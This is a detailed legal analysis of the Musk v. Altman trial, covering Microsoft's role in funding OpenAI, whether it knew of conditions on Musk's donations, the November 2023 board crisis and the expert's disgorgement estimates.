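Jurors did not hear that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had looked into the 2025 restructuring and not objected. Gonzalez Rogers excluded their decisions, in part because no one from either office would be in court for Musk's lawyers to question. California's agreement with OpenAI also stated that it had no effect on other cases.

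### What Microsoft contributed

In its request for summary judgment, Microsoft argued about what it knew and did not separately contest that its help was substantial. It also said it had never *intended* to assist a breach. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the law does not separately require intent. Someone who aids a breach only has to mean to do the act that helps, and Microsoft plainly meant to sign its agreements.

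At trial, Musk's lawyers argued that each deal had given Microsoft more of the charity's technology and earnings. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026) listed the terms Nadella went through on 11 May. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's models, though OpenAI could sell them too. It could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten people OpenAI employed. It also kept its say in OpenAI's "major decisions". The early agreements denied Microsoft the most valuable technology by giving it nothing once OpenAI reached AGI, but the 2025 restructuring removed that limit.

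Nadella replied that Microsoft had intellectual property rights but no control over OpenAI, according to Redmond Magazine's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*. Molo confronted him with an interview in which he had said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella said he meant the technology and wanted to explain that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed.

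The nonprofit seemed to have little left to do. GeekWire reported that Nadella, under questioning, said he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and of no grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* presented his answers as support for Musk's claim that the nonprofit was a shell. An investor's lack of knowledge is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with OpenAI's earlier transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology to the for-profit side. Molo told the jury that the nonprofit had hired staff only a month before the trial and that they mainly made grants.

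Microsoft's lead trial lawyer, Russell Cohen, told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that Microsoft became involved only after Musk had abandoned OpenAI and left it in need of computing power and capital. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm four months before Microsoft first invested. This timing is a good defense against any claim about the promises of 2017 or the creation of the for-profit arm, but no defense to a breach in January 2023, when Microsoft was the other party to the deal.

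Before trial, Musk had said that every Microsoft investment harmed him, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the jury to decide which, if any, had done so. By closing arguments he accepted the 2019 and 2021 deals, a position related to the time limit on his claims. This created a problem for him because Microsoft had obtained its first exclusive licence and its vote on major decisions in 2019. If those terms were compatible with the trust, Musk had to show that the 2023 deal was different in kind because of its size, its wider rights to technology and a profit cap that grew by 20% a year. It also became harder to blame Microsoft for the nonprofit's loss of staff, which resulted from the 2019 reorganisation.

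### The virtuous cycle

Cohen told the jury that Microsoft had helped OpenAI succeed. He described a "virtuous cycle" in which Microsoft's money paid for better models, their success created a need for more capital, and Microsoft supplied that too. According to eNCA's *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, Nadella argued that if the pie grew, the nonprofit's share would grow with it.

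The technical evidence came from Sutskever, who compared OpenAI's 2017 and 2024 models to an ant and a cat. Cohen showed the jury a picture of a very small ant and a very large cat. Gonzalez Rogers asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital. He answered, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer."

Both sides used large numbers, which came from different dates and measured different things.

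| Figure given at the time of the trial | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue from the relationship | About $9.5 billion | Up to March 2025 |
| Microsoft's spending on the partnership | More than $100 billion | Investments, data centres and the cost of running OpenAI's computing, up to June 2026 |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | About $135 billion | Value in October 2025 |
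| The foundation's stake in OpenAI | About $200 billion | Value at the time of the trial |

The first two figures come from Michael Wetter, who works on deals at Microsoft. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v. Altman courtroom showdown* gave the end date for the revenue figure, which was more than a year before the trial. Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (2026) explained what the spending included. The difference between the two figures does not show a $90 billion loss, because they cover different periods, the revenue excludes the rise in Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, and much of the spending went on data centres that Microsoft owns. Cohen described the $100 billion more loosely than Wetter, as money Microsoft "has spent or will spend".

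Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the foundation did, 27% compared with 26%. The $135 billion value given for Microsoft's stake implies a company worth $500 billion, but by the end of March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that price, Microsoft's stake would be worth $230 billion and the foundation's about $222 billion, before allowing for any new shares that had diluted both stakes.

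Microsoft could hardly deny that $100 billion of help was substantial assistance, so its defence on that point depended on what it had helped OpenAI to do. Sutskever's evidence shows that OpenAI needed a great deal of capital, but not that it had to give an investor exclusive rights or a cap that rose every year to get it. Nadella's best point was the risk Microsoft took. He testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had held back its own AI teams to make the investment. He also said that other investors had passed on OpenAI in its early days. If no one else would have paid for the computers on easier terms, OpenAI had to accept Microsoft's terms to pursue its mission. That is more plausible for 2019 than for 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success.

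### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, relying partly on a report by Sutskever that accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying". The dismissal was the board's clearest attempt to use its control over the business, and it failed within five days.

Nadella testified that the board had not warned him and never gave him a specific reason. He called its handling of the matter "amateur city". By the next morning Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and to buy out their OpenAI shares. One of OpenAI's founders estimated the cost at about $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion. Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft. Sutskever then voted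 with the rest of the board to bring Altman back, because he feared OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

Witnesses disagreed about what Nadella had asked for. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, recalled that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", in testimony quoted by Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Nadella said he had never demanded Altman's return. Both could be telling the truth, since Microsoft had a job offer open to OpenAI's entire staff and didn't need to demand anything.

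Microsoft's executives also discussed who should sit on OpenAI's new board. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* published the names from a text thread of 21 November between Altman, Nadella, Scott and Smith. Scott gave the "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that this was because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. When Altman proposed a board of Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and the existing director Adam D'Angelo, Smith called Summers "too risky". Altman asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

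Musk's lawyers saw the thread as evidence that Microsoft had helped choose the members of a charity's board on which it had no seat. They asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. He replied that safety had not been the problem and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. Microsoft's side said that Altman had asked for its views and that the board could ignore them. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella answered "None" when asked what options Microsoft would have had if the board had ignored its views.

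The appointments fall somewhere between these two descriptions. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, so Microsoft did not have a veto. But Altman was seeking Microsoft's consent to the people who would supervise him on the charity's behalf, and Nadella judged at least two candidates by Microsoft's competitive interests. The episode is weak evidence that Microsoft aided a breach, because it happened ten months after the deal that Musk called the breach. It bears more on whether the nonprofit could still restrain the business afterwards.

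### Whether a richer charity can still be a wronged one

In response to the $200 billion defence, Molo told the jury that a bank robber who takes $1 million cannot defend himself by pointing out that he left $100 million in the bank. The comparison assumes that the foundation already had its wealth before the deals Musk attacked, as the bank had its money before the robbery. The defendants denied this, saying that most of the foundation's wealth exists because of those deals.

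The judge's hospital example is a harder test. Suppose a donor gives a hospital $38 million to study one disease and publish all the results. The hospital moves its laboratory into a company and sells an investor exclusive rights to the discoveries for $10 billion. The hospital's shares in the company are soon worth $200 billion, but the results stay secret.

The donor still has a good claim, because an investment can enrich a charity and also help to breach its trust. The hospital had to use the gift in a particular way, and growing richer does not meet that duty. A larger endowment would not have filled the empty professorship in the 2005 university case. Paying a fair price does not protect the investor either. In *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), which Gonzalez Rogers cited in her pretrial order, a California appeal court held that investors who had bought shares in a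 company could be made to surrender their profits for aiding its founders' breach of duty.

Suppose instead that the donor asked only for a cure and said nothing about publishing. The company may then be a sensible way to pay for the cure, and the investor has helped the hospital carry out the trust. Microsoft's virtuous cycle works as a defence in this second case but not in the first. Musk's gift resembles the first case only if openness and nonprofit status were terms of the gift. If they were the founders' plan for reaching a shared goal, it resembles the second. On openness, the word "seek" in the founding papers suggests a plan. Musk had stronger evidence on nonprofit status, but he still had to explain why a nonprofit that controls the company, at least on paper, had stopped being a nonprofit in substance.

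The $200 billion cannot settle either point. It matters more to the size of any loss, which Molo also raised by asking the jury how much the charity might have had if no one had breached the trust.

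## Whether Microsoft knew of a breach

Even if Microsoft's money had paid for a breach of trust, the company would be liable only if Musk also proved that it knew what it was helping OpenAI to do. Knowledge was the element Microsoft contested when it asked for summary judgment, and its lawyers organised much of their trial defence around it. Cohen told The American Lawyer that his only two relevant questions about OpenAI's founding and Musk's departure were whether Microsoft was involved and whether the witness had ever told Microsoft about it.

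### Suspicion and knowledge in *Casey*

The legal test comes from *Casey v. U.S. Bank National Ass'n* (2005), a case about stolen money. Justice Ikola wrote for a California appeal court that aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the "specific primary wrong" that the defendant assisted.

A company called DFJ Italia raised about $47.6 million by telling investors that a royal Sicilian family trust worth billions stood behind it. According to the complaint, several of its officers diverted more than $36 million through bank accounts in the names of sham companies. After DFJ went bankrupt, its bankruptcy trustee sued three banks. He alleged that the banks had opened accounts with invalid tax numbers, paid obviously forged cheques and let the officers carry about $6 million in cash out of the vaults in unmarked duffel bags. He also alleged that the banks knew the officers were at least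 laundering money.

Ikola held that these allegations were not enough. The officers had wronged DFJ by stealing from it, but the trustee had not alleged that the banks knew whose money was in the accounts. A bank could be certain that its customers were criminals without knowing that they were stealing from DFJ. The trustee had alleged only that the banks knew "something fishy" was going on. The appeal court let him rewrite his complaint because nobody had argued about this gap in the lower court.

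Ikola compared two federal cases. In one, a lender had discovered that a company called Sharp was overstating how much its customers owed. The court held that this did not amount to knowing that Sharp's owners were also siphoning off $44 million. In the other, investors who had lost about $250 million alleged that four banks knew an investment adviser, Reed Slatkin, was running a Ponzi scheme and had departed from normal procedures to accommodate him. Their claim went ahead because they alleged that the banks knew of the same wrong the banks were accused of aiding.

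Defendants seldom admit to guilty knowledge, so a plaintiff may prove it with circumstantial evidence. In the January ruling, published on FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers accepted that this includes evidence that a defendant "must have known" the relevant facts. That is a stricter standard than "should have known". If a driver passes three large warning signs in daylight with his eyes on the road, a jury can conclude that he must have seen them. If he was looking at his phone and missed them, he should have known what was on them but did not actually know. A federal appeals court applied the same distinction when the Paskenta Band, a Californian tribe, sued Umpqua Bank over transactions by the tribe's employees. The court held, in the ruling on FindLaw, that irregularities calling for further investigation were not enough to prove actual knowledge.

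Microsoft is not a bank, which weakens the comparison with *Casey* a little. Ikola insisted on a strict reading partly because California banks have no general duty to police customers' accounts, and because doing so would invade privacy and slow payments. A company investing $10 billion has months to ask questions and can demand documents, so a jury could more easily infer that Microsoft had learned a given fact. But the requirement of actual knowledge is not limited to banks, since Ikola traced it to a 1908 California Supreme Court decision about a fraudulent land sale.

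The missing fact in *Casey* was whose money was in the accounts, and the equivalent in Musk's case was the terms of his gifts. Musk had strong evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was a nonprofit and that he was a major donor, but he had to ask the jury to infer that Microsoft also knew his donations carried enforceable conditions.

### What Microsoft plainly knew

Nadella circulated OpenAI's founding announcement within a day of its release in December 2015. GeekWire reported that he asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, and wondered how the new lab could stay truly "open" if it was tied to Amazon's cloud. An August 2016 Microsoft slide deck described OpenAI as a nonprofit that did not need to generate a financial return, and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair. Gonzalez Rogers also cited evidence that Microsoft's executives knew Musk was a major donor.

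Microsoft could also see how commercial OpenAI was becoming. In February 2021, while the two companies were negotiating the second investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, who managed OpenAI's partnerships, recorded in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before investing again, though this is second-hand evidence of what the two men said. The email and the notes come from exhibits filed by Musk's side, which GeekWire cautioned were a partial record selected to support his claims.

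Knowing all this did not make it wrong for Microsoft to invest. Charities may own businesses and sell rights to their discoveries. A drug company that licenses a university's patent knows that the university is a charity and can find out who its donors are, but their names do not reveal the terms of their gifts.

### Scott's question about the donors

The email closest to those terms was one Kevin Scott sent to Nadella and others on 7 March 2018, about two weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he asked. He wrote that he could not imagine they had paid for an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

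Scott understood the donors' likely objection to a commercial OpenAI before Microsoft invested anything. He described what they had paid for as "open" and what might replace it as "closed" and "for profit". Though an outsider, he had come close to guessing both conditions, openness and nonprofit status, that Musk later said he had attached to his gifts.

But Scott was guessing when he wrote that he wondered and could not imagine. He based this on the donors' ideology and mentioned no promise or agreement. He was also reacting to a different plan from the one OpenAI carried out. Altman had just told Microsoft about a commercial venture to sell AI training hardware and related services. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company a year after Scott wrote, and the deal that Musk called the breach came almost five years after he wrote.

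According to GeekWire, Scott testified on 13 May 2026 that he had been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, and had not meant to raise larger questions about its mission. OpenAI had recently left Microsoft's cloud for Google's, Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google in AI, and he feared the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board.

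Later in 2018, Scott had dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive, and learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. Altman was raising $500 million and had designed a capped-profit structure, which Scott found "surprising and interesting". The judge had earlier dated Hoffman's arrival on the board to March 2018, the month of the email, so Scott either heard the news late or misremembered the order of events.

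Scott's account is plausible, since a technology chief comparing suppliers has more reason to worry about a distraction than about trust law. But it only partly answers the question in his email. Scott had written about "donors" in the plural, and Hoffman's approval could not show that Musk, who had given far more than anyone else, also approved. Asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue a commercial plan is also close to asking whether it was free to do so. Cohen told the jury that Microsoft "took time to get answers to those questions" before it went ahead, GeekWire reported, but the answer Scott described concerned one donor, Hoffman, who was about to become an investor.

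On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer also challenged Scott's testimony that, when he wrote the email, he had no understanding of whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. The lawyer showed him an earlier message from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, who had written that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. He may have forgotten it, or he may have distinguished sharing research from releasing software, but his own phrase "open effort" makes it hard to believe that he had no understanding at all. The exchange damaged his credibility more than it advanced Musk's case on the conditions, because Horvitz was describing OpenAI's own principle and not a donor's terms.

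Citing Hoffman, rather than Musk, as the donor Scott had in mind helps Microsoft less than its lawyers may have hoped. In January, Gonzalez Rogers described the alleged breach as one of duties to "OpenAI's donors, including Musk". Under that description, an executive who knew that OpenAI was betraying its major donors would still have known of the breach, even if he was thinking of a donor other than Musk. Scott's better defence was that he did not know of any betrayal and had only asked whether the donors would mind.

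### The meeting of October 2020

In September 2020, Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, and in October Microsoft's executives discussed his views. According to notes of the meeting, Nadella said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Someone also spoke of not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The object of "owning" is missing, and Gonzalez Rogers wrote that it was "presumably" OpenAI.

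The notes show that Nadella knew before the 2021 and 2023 investments that Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, objected to its becoming closed. Microsoft could not later claim to have thought Musk was content. The remark about getting caught up in something also suggests that someone in the room saw a risk in being so close to OpenAI.

Nobody wrote down what the risk was. It could have been a donor's lawsuit, but a company that seems to own a supplier in which it holds only a financial interest might equally worry about competition regulators, its accounts or the press. GeekWire read the passage as a discussion of how the relationship looked from outside, which would make it less of an admission. Musk also had not mentioned any terms attached to his money in his public complaint, and a donor can be angry at what a charity has become without having a right to stop it. Relying too heavily on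 that complaint could also have hurt Musk's case, because if Microsoft learned of a breach from it in 2020, he must have known of the breach himself, and he did not sue Microsoft until 2024.

Microsoft cited Musk's failure to object privately as evidence that it had not known of a breach. On 11 May 2026, Jay Jurata, a Microsoft lawyer, questioned Nadella about the announcement of the 2019 investment, the 2020 GPT-3 licence and the $10 billion investment of 2023. GeekWire reported that Jurata asked after each one whether Musk had contacted Nadella to object, and each time Nadella said no. Nadella added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers.

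This was effective testimony, but it proves very little about 2020, since Musk had objected in public and Nadella had discussed the objection with colleagues. It is stronger evidence for 2023. Molo told the jury, Piedmont Exedra reported, that Musk learned the terms of the third deal in late 2022 and thought it amounted to stealing the charity. Microsoft signed the deal in January 2023. If Musk had called Nadella before then and told him about the conditions, Musk would have had direct proof that Microsoft knew of them when it signed the deal he was suing over.

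Nadella could have made the same call. Scott had asked in 2018 whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's plans, and Nadella had the phone number of the biggest donor, Musk. But under *Casey*, failing to ask does not amount to knowledge. The trustee in that case lost on this point even after accusing the banks of wilfully ignoring what their customers were doing.

### The plan to remove the nonprofit from control

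In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft plans to restructure OpenAI. He mentioned the difficulties of its "unusual structure", in which a nonprofit controlled an increasingly commercial company. According to the ruling on FindLaw, one aim was to end the nonprofit's formal control of the business and so "mitigate private benefit risk". A charity can lose its US tax exemption if it does too much for private interests, and OpenAI was evidently worried that its nonprofit might be seen as doing this.

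This plan is arguably better evidence for Musk than Scott's email, though it drew less attention at trial. It came from OpenAI, went to Microsoft eleven months before the $10 billion deal, and connected the nonprofit's control of a profitable business with a legal problem. If Microsoft also knew that Musk had donated on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, it could hardly have read the plan without seeing the conflict.

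Without that extra fact, the plan leaves the same gap as in the Sharp case, where the lender knew about one kind of misconduct but not the kind it was accused of assisting. The tax authorities enforce the rule against private benefit, which protects the public. Breaking a donor's conditions is a separate wrong, and a charity can commit either wrong without the other. OpenAI's wish to reduce a tax risk could even have reassured an investor that OpenAI's lawyers were attending to the rules.

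OpenAI also had not carried out the plan before the 2023 deal. The nonprofit still formally controlled the business when Microsoft invested the $10 billion, and its board was able to dismiss Altman that November. Microsoft knew that OpenAI had considered ending the nonprofit's control, but this does not show that it knew its own deal would end that control in substance.

### What Microsoft looked for

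Microsoft's case on knowledge began with a lack of evidence that it knew of any duties owed to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that there might be no deposition testimony that anyone had told Microsoft of such duties. OpenAI had assured Microsoft in their contracts that their deals would not breach any obligation to a third party. OpenAI had also disclosed no agreement with Musk in its 2016 application to the Internal Revenue Service for tax exemption.

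The tax application is the weakest of these. Musk kept donating until 2020, and he relied partly on assurances from 2017, which OpenAI could not have disclosed in its 2016 application. He also had no signed contract, but a charitable trust does not require one. The application is consistent with Musk attaching no conditions to his donations, but also with him attaching them in conversation and email, as he claimed.

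Scott testified that Microsoft had a "substantial amount of diligence" to do before investing, covering technical, financial, legal and governance questions. Wetter, who worked on the deals, said that Microsoft's normal process had turned up "no conditions related to Elon Musk". In closing arguments, Cohen said that Microsoft had found no such conditions because none existed.

Thorough diligence makes it more believable that Microsoft would have found a written restriction if there had been one. But every document its lawyers read about OpenAI's purpose also made it harder for Microsoft to deny that it understood the mission. Musk's lawyers were surely right that Microsoft must have read OpenAI's founding papers, though those papers described what OpenAI was for and contained no terms agreed with Musk.

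It is less clear how far the inquiries went. Scott testified that he did not know whether Microsoft had checked specifically for compliance with nonprofit law, since others had handled the legal work. If nobody checked, Microsoft was careless, given that Scott himself had raised the subject of donors. But Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew of a breach, and carelessness would only support a claim that it should have known.

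Microsoft's lawyers sometimes overstated what their witnesses had established. After the verdict, Dechert (2026), which represented the company, announced that Nadella's testimony had "confirmed that no conditions were ever placed on Musk's donations". Nadella had not been a party to Musk's dealings with Altman, so he could not confirm anything about them. Jurata was more accurate when he said to The American Lawyer that nobody had told Microsoft its partnership breached Musk's supposed conditions. Sutskever, a founder and long-serving director of OpenAI, was better placed to speak about the conditions themselves. If he knew of no promise to Musk, an outside investor probably would not have learned of one.

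### The terms of the gifts

The conditions on Musk's gifts mattered most because, without them, Microsoft's investments could not have aided a breach. If the gifts were general support, there was no breach for Microsoft to know about, however much it knew about OpenAI's history. Cohen's claim that the conditions did not exist was therefore a complete answer on both the trust and Microsoft's knowledge. If the jury had found that there was a trust, he would have had to rely on the narrower argument that nobody had told Microsoft about it.

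It was hard for Musk to prove both the trust and Microsoft's knowledge with the same evidence. His best proof of a specific gift was in private messages, such as his 2015 texts with Altman, to which Microsoft was not a party. Microsoft had read about OpenAI's public mission, and this was his best proof of its knowledge, but OpenAI argued that a donation to that mission was just a general gift.

In January, Gonzalez Rogers took the view that a donor's specific purpose could be the same as the charity's own mission. This helped Musk, because it meant Microsoft could have learned the substance of his terms without seeing his messages. Microsoft knew that OpenAI had promised to be an open nonprofit and that Musk had paid for much of it, and one of its senior executives thought the donors would never have funded anything else. A jury could conclude from these facts that Microsoft must have known.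 The argument became harder to make at trial, when the judge gave the jurors her narrower example of a specific gift.

Microsoft could also have learned of a donor's terms through Hoffman, who was on both companies' boards when Microsoft made each of its three main investments and was the person best placed to pass them on. But this shows only that he had the opportunity. Gonzalez Rogers did not list him among the evidence that Microsoft knew, and the one thing Scott said he had learned about Hoffman, that he was backing the for-profit company, would have suggested that donors had no objection.

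Even an executive who knew of the conditions might not have known that OpenAI was breaking them. The wording Ikola adopted requires the defendant to know that the other party's conduct "constitutes a breach of duty". Because the nonprofit still had formal control in January 2023, someone at Microsoft could honestly have believed that OpenAI was keeping a promise to remain a nonprofit. It would have been harder to believe that OpenAI was keeping a promise of openness, because Microsoft itself had bargained for exclusive rights. But OpenAI's founding papers gave Musk weaker support for the openness condition than for the nonprofit one.

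### What the January ruling decided

Gonzalez Rogers wrote in January that Musk had identified "considerable evidence" of Microsoft's knowledge, which raised "a triable issue of fact". Bloomberg Government quoted the first phrase, but it was not a provisional verdict, because she was deciding only whether a reasonable jury could find that Microsoft knew. At trial, Musk would have to persuade the jury that Microsoft probably did know.

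The judge read the unfinished phrase in the October 2020 notes as referring to OpenAI. On summary judgment she had to draw such inferences in Musk's favour, but a juror could have declined to. She treated Scott's email the same way. She wrote that OpenAI's assurances to Microsoft and the absence of any testimony about a warning "only" contradicted Musk's version and did not negate the evidence supporting it, so the conflicting evidence had to be weighed at trial.

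The jurors also had more evidence in May than the judge had in January. The judge had Scott's words from 2018 on paper, while the jurors heard him say that he had been thinking of Hoffman and watched Musk's lawyer confront him with the message from Horvitz. They could have believed him and still found that Microsoft knew of a breach from the 2022 plan. They could also have found no proof that it knew the terms of Musk's gifts, even if they disbelieved him. According to Local News Matters, the questions about whether Musk had sued in time came first on the verdict form. Law360 reported that the jurors answered those questions against him and so did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach.

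## What Musk wanted Microsoft to give up

Musk asked for disgorgement, a court order that would have made Microsoft surrender the gains from its alleged wrongdoing if the jury had found it liable. He could not ask Microsoft to return his donations because it had never received them. Three weeks before the trial, he also asked the court to undo the October 2025 restructuring, which had given Microsoft its 27% stake in OpenAI.

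### Why someone who aids a breach can owe its profits

Disgorgement takes away a defendant's gain, even if it is larger than the plaintiff's loss, while ordinary damages compensate the plaintiff for the loss. Suppose an agent betrays a client by selling the client's land too cheaply to a friend who knows about the betrayal. If the friend resells the land at a $1 million profit, the client can claim that profit from the friend, although the client never gave the friend anything.

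Musk's stand-alone unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft had failed because he had given the company nothing directly. Disgorgement for aiding and abetting doesn't require a direct contribution, because it depends on what the defendant gained from the wrong, not on who provided it. Gonzalez Rogers took this rule from *American Master Lease*, a 2014 California case, in the January ruling (available on FindLaw).

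Under the rule, a wrongdoer owes only the part of the net increase in its assets that the wrong caused. Microsoft could therefore have deducted what it spent and argued that its gains had other causes, such as its own computers or the work of OpenAI's researchers.

### Wazzan's calculation

Musk's only damages expert was C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist. Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported his total the day after Musk's lawyers filed it on 16 January. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI lawsuits, gave the split:

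| Sought from | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

For OpenAI, Wazzan multiplied three numbers: the value of the for-profit company, the nonprofit's share of it, and the percentage of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. He valued the company at $500 billion and used a nonprofit share of 26.2%, which makes the nonprofit's stake worth $131 billion. He credited Musk with 50% to 75% of that, or $65.5 billion to about $98 billion. The lower figure matches his low estimate, but the upper one is below his high estimate, so for that he must have used a higher company value or a larger nonprofit stake.

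The 50% to 75% came from four factors, which Gonzalez Rogers listed in her pretrial order of 25 March:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for him in a 2017 table of who would own a for-profit OpenAI
- his current stake in xAI
- his non-financial help, such as recruiting

Musk's own figure for the first factor, about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, falls inside the range.

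Wazzan assumed that 26.2% of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI should flow back to the nonprofit, and he again credited Musk with 50% to 75% of that amount. Applied to the full $135 billion stake, this method gives $17.7 billion to $26.5 billion. His own range is lower, and its bottom end implies that he started from gains of about $102 billion. He may have deducted some of Microsoft's costs, but subtracting the $13.75 billion it had invested would lower the bottom figure only to $15.9 billion.

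The high total was about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk had donated. His lawyers, quoted by PYMNTS, compared him to an early startup investor, who may make gains "many orders of magnitude greater" than the original investment. But unlike an investor, who gets shares in return for the risk, Musk gave his money away. The comparison explains how his donations could have helped create a much larger sum, but not why he should own it.

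### The objections

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to keep most of this from the jury. OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), a joint brief filed on 6 February, sets out their objections.

They called the 50% to 75% range a "black box" because Wazzan never explained how he combined the four factors to reach it. He had written that Musk's contributions had to be compared with other people's, but he testified that he had not worked out a share for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the staff. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, then admitted at his deposition that he did not know who Kingma was.

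The lawyers also attacked the factors themselves. The 2017 table was for a company the founders never created, and Musk's proposed stake in it depended on a $100 million investment he did not make. Wazzan had listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI. These are serious problems. Musk's share of the early donations at least concerns OpenAI, but his stake in xAI is no evidence of what he contributed to OpenAI years earlier.

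Microsoft had two further objections. First, its lawyers argued that Wazzan was double counting by adding part of Microsoft's stake, because Musk's side had accepted that the three-step calculation already covered everything OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained. Second, they argued that the two percentages had nothing to do with Microsoft's conduct. Neither the nonprofit's 26.2% share of OpenAI nor Musk's share of the nonprofit's early support indicates how much of Microsoft's profit came from helping a breach. When asked why he had not analysed what Microsoft did, Wazzan said this was "not necessary" because he had assumed that Microsoft was liable.

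The second objection is stronger. The nonprofit's stake and Microsoft's are separate holdings, so taking something from each need not count the same money twice. But Microsoft would have to give up all the profit the wrong had caused if its gains were wrongful, and nothing otherwise. Wazzan's percentages produced a figure between the two without a clear reason.

Wazzan's estimate also covered all of Microsoft's investments, but by closing arguments Musk attacked only the 2023 deal. That deal carried $60 billion of the original $92 billion in capped rights. Measured by those rights, about a third of the gains Wazzan had counted would no longer be wrongful even by Musk's account.

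### The judge's doubts

Gonzalez Rogers heard the dispute on 13 March. She was sceptical of Wazzan's figures, according to Drew's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*, but she let him testify. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she explained that the issue was whether his method was too unreliable for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with him. She thought startups were hard to value and the facts were unusual enough to excuse a new method. If he had picked convenient factors, the defendants could bring that out in cross-examination. A damages expert may also assume liability, because other witnesses have to prove it.

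She left the question of double counting until after the trial, but said Musk could not recover the same money twice. Her ruling therefore gave Wazzan's numbers very little support. She had also indicated at the hearing that the jury's view on damages would only be advisory and that she would probably not allow the punitive damages Musk had requested on top of disgorgement, as Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* reported.

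### The different totals in the press

Most of the totals in the press come from Wazzan's two ranges. The exact maximum, $134.49 billion, rounds down to $134 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) gave $135 billion, probably because the maximum's two parts, rounded to $109.4 billion and $25.1 billion, add up to $134.5 billion, which rounds up. Drew's figure of $109 billion covered OpenAI alone. Delouya and Gold (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, rounded the total to "around $130 billion".

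The totals of $150 billion and $180 billion are harder to explain. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) attributed the $180 billion to CNBC and gave no calculation. Someone may have updated Wazzan's figures to reflect the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $852 billion by the end of March. But raising his whole range in proportion gives $134 billion to $229 billion, and neither press total matches either end. Wazzan's January figures are the only ones with a known method.

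### Sending the money to the charity

Musk sought the money for himself until 7 April 2026, when his lawyers changed the request. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) promised not to seek anything that would benefit him personally and asked the court to return "all ill-gotten gains, including Microsoft's, to the OpenAI charity".

The new request suited a charitable trust claim better, because Musk had given the money away for good and a donor's natural remedy was to have it used as promised. But the request also made most of Wazzan's estimate useless. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in its reply of 10 April that he had calculated the gains of only one OpenAI defendant, the nonprofit. When asked how much of OpenAI's wrongful gain belonged to the nonprofit, he had answered, "All of it." The $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion was therefore money the charity would have paid to Musk,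 and ordering the charity to pay itself instead would not enrich it.

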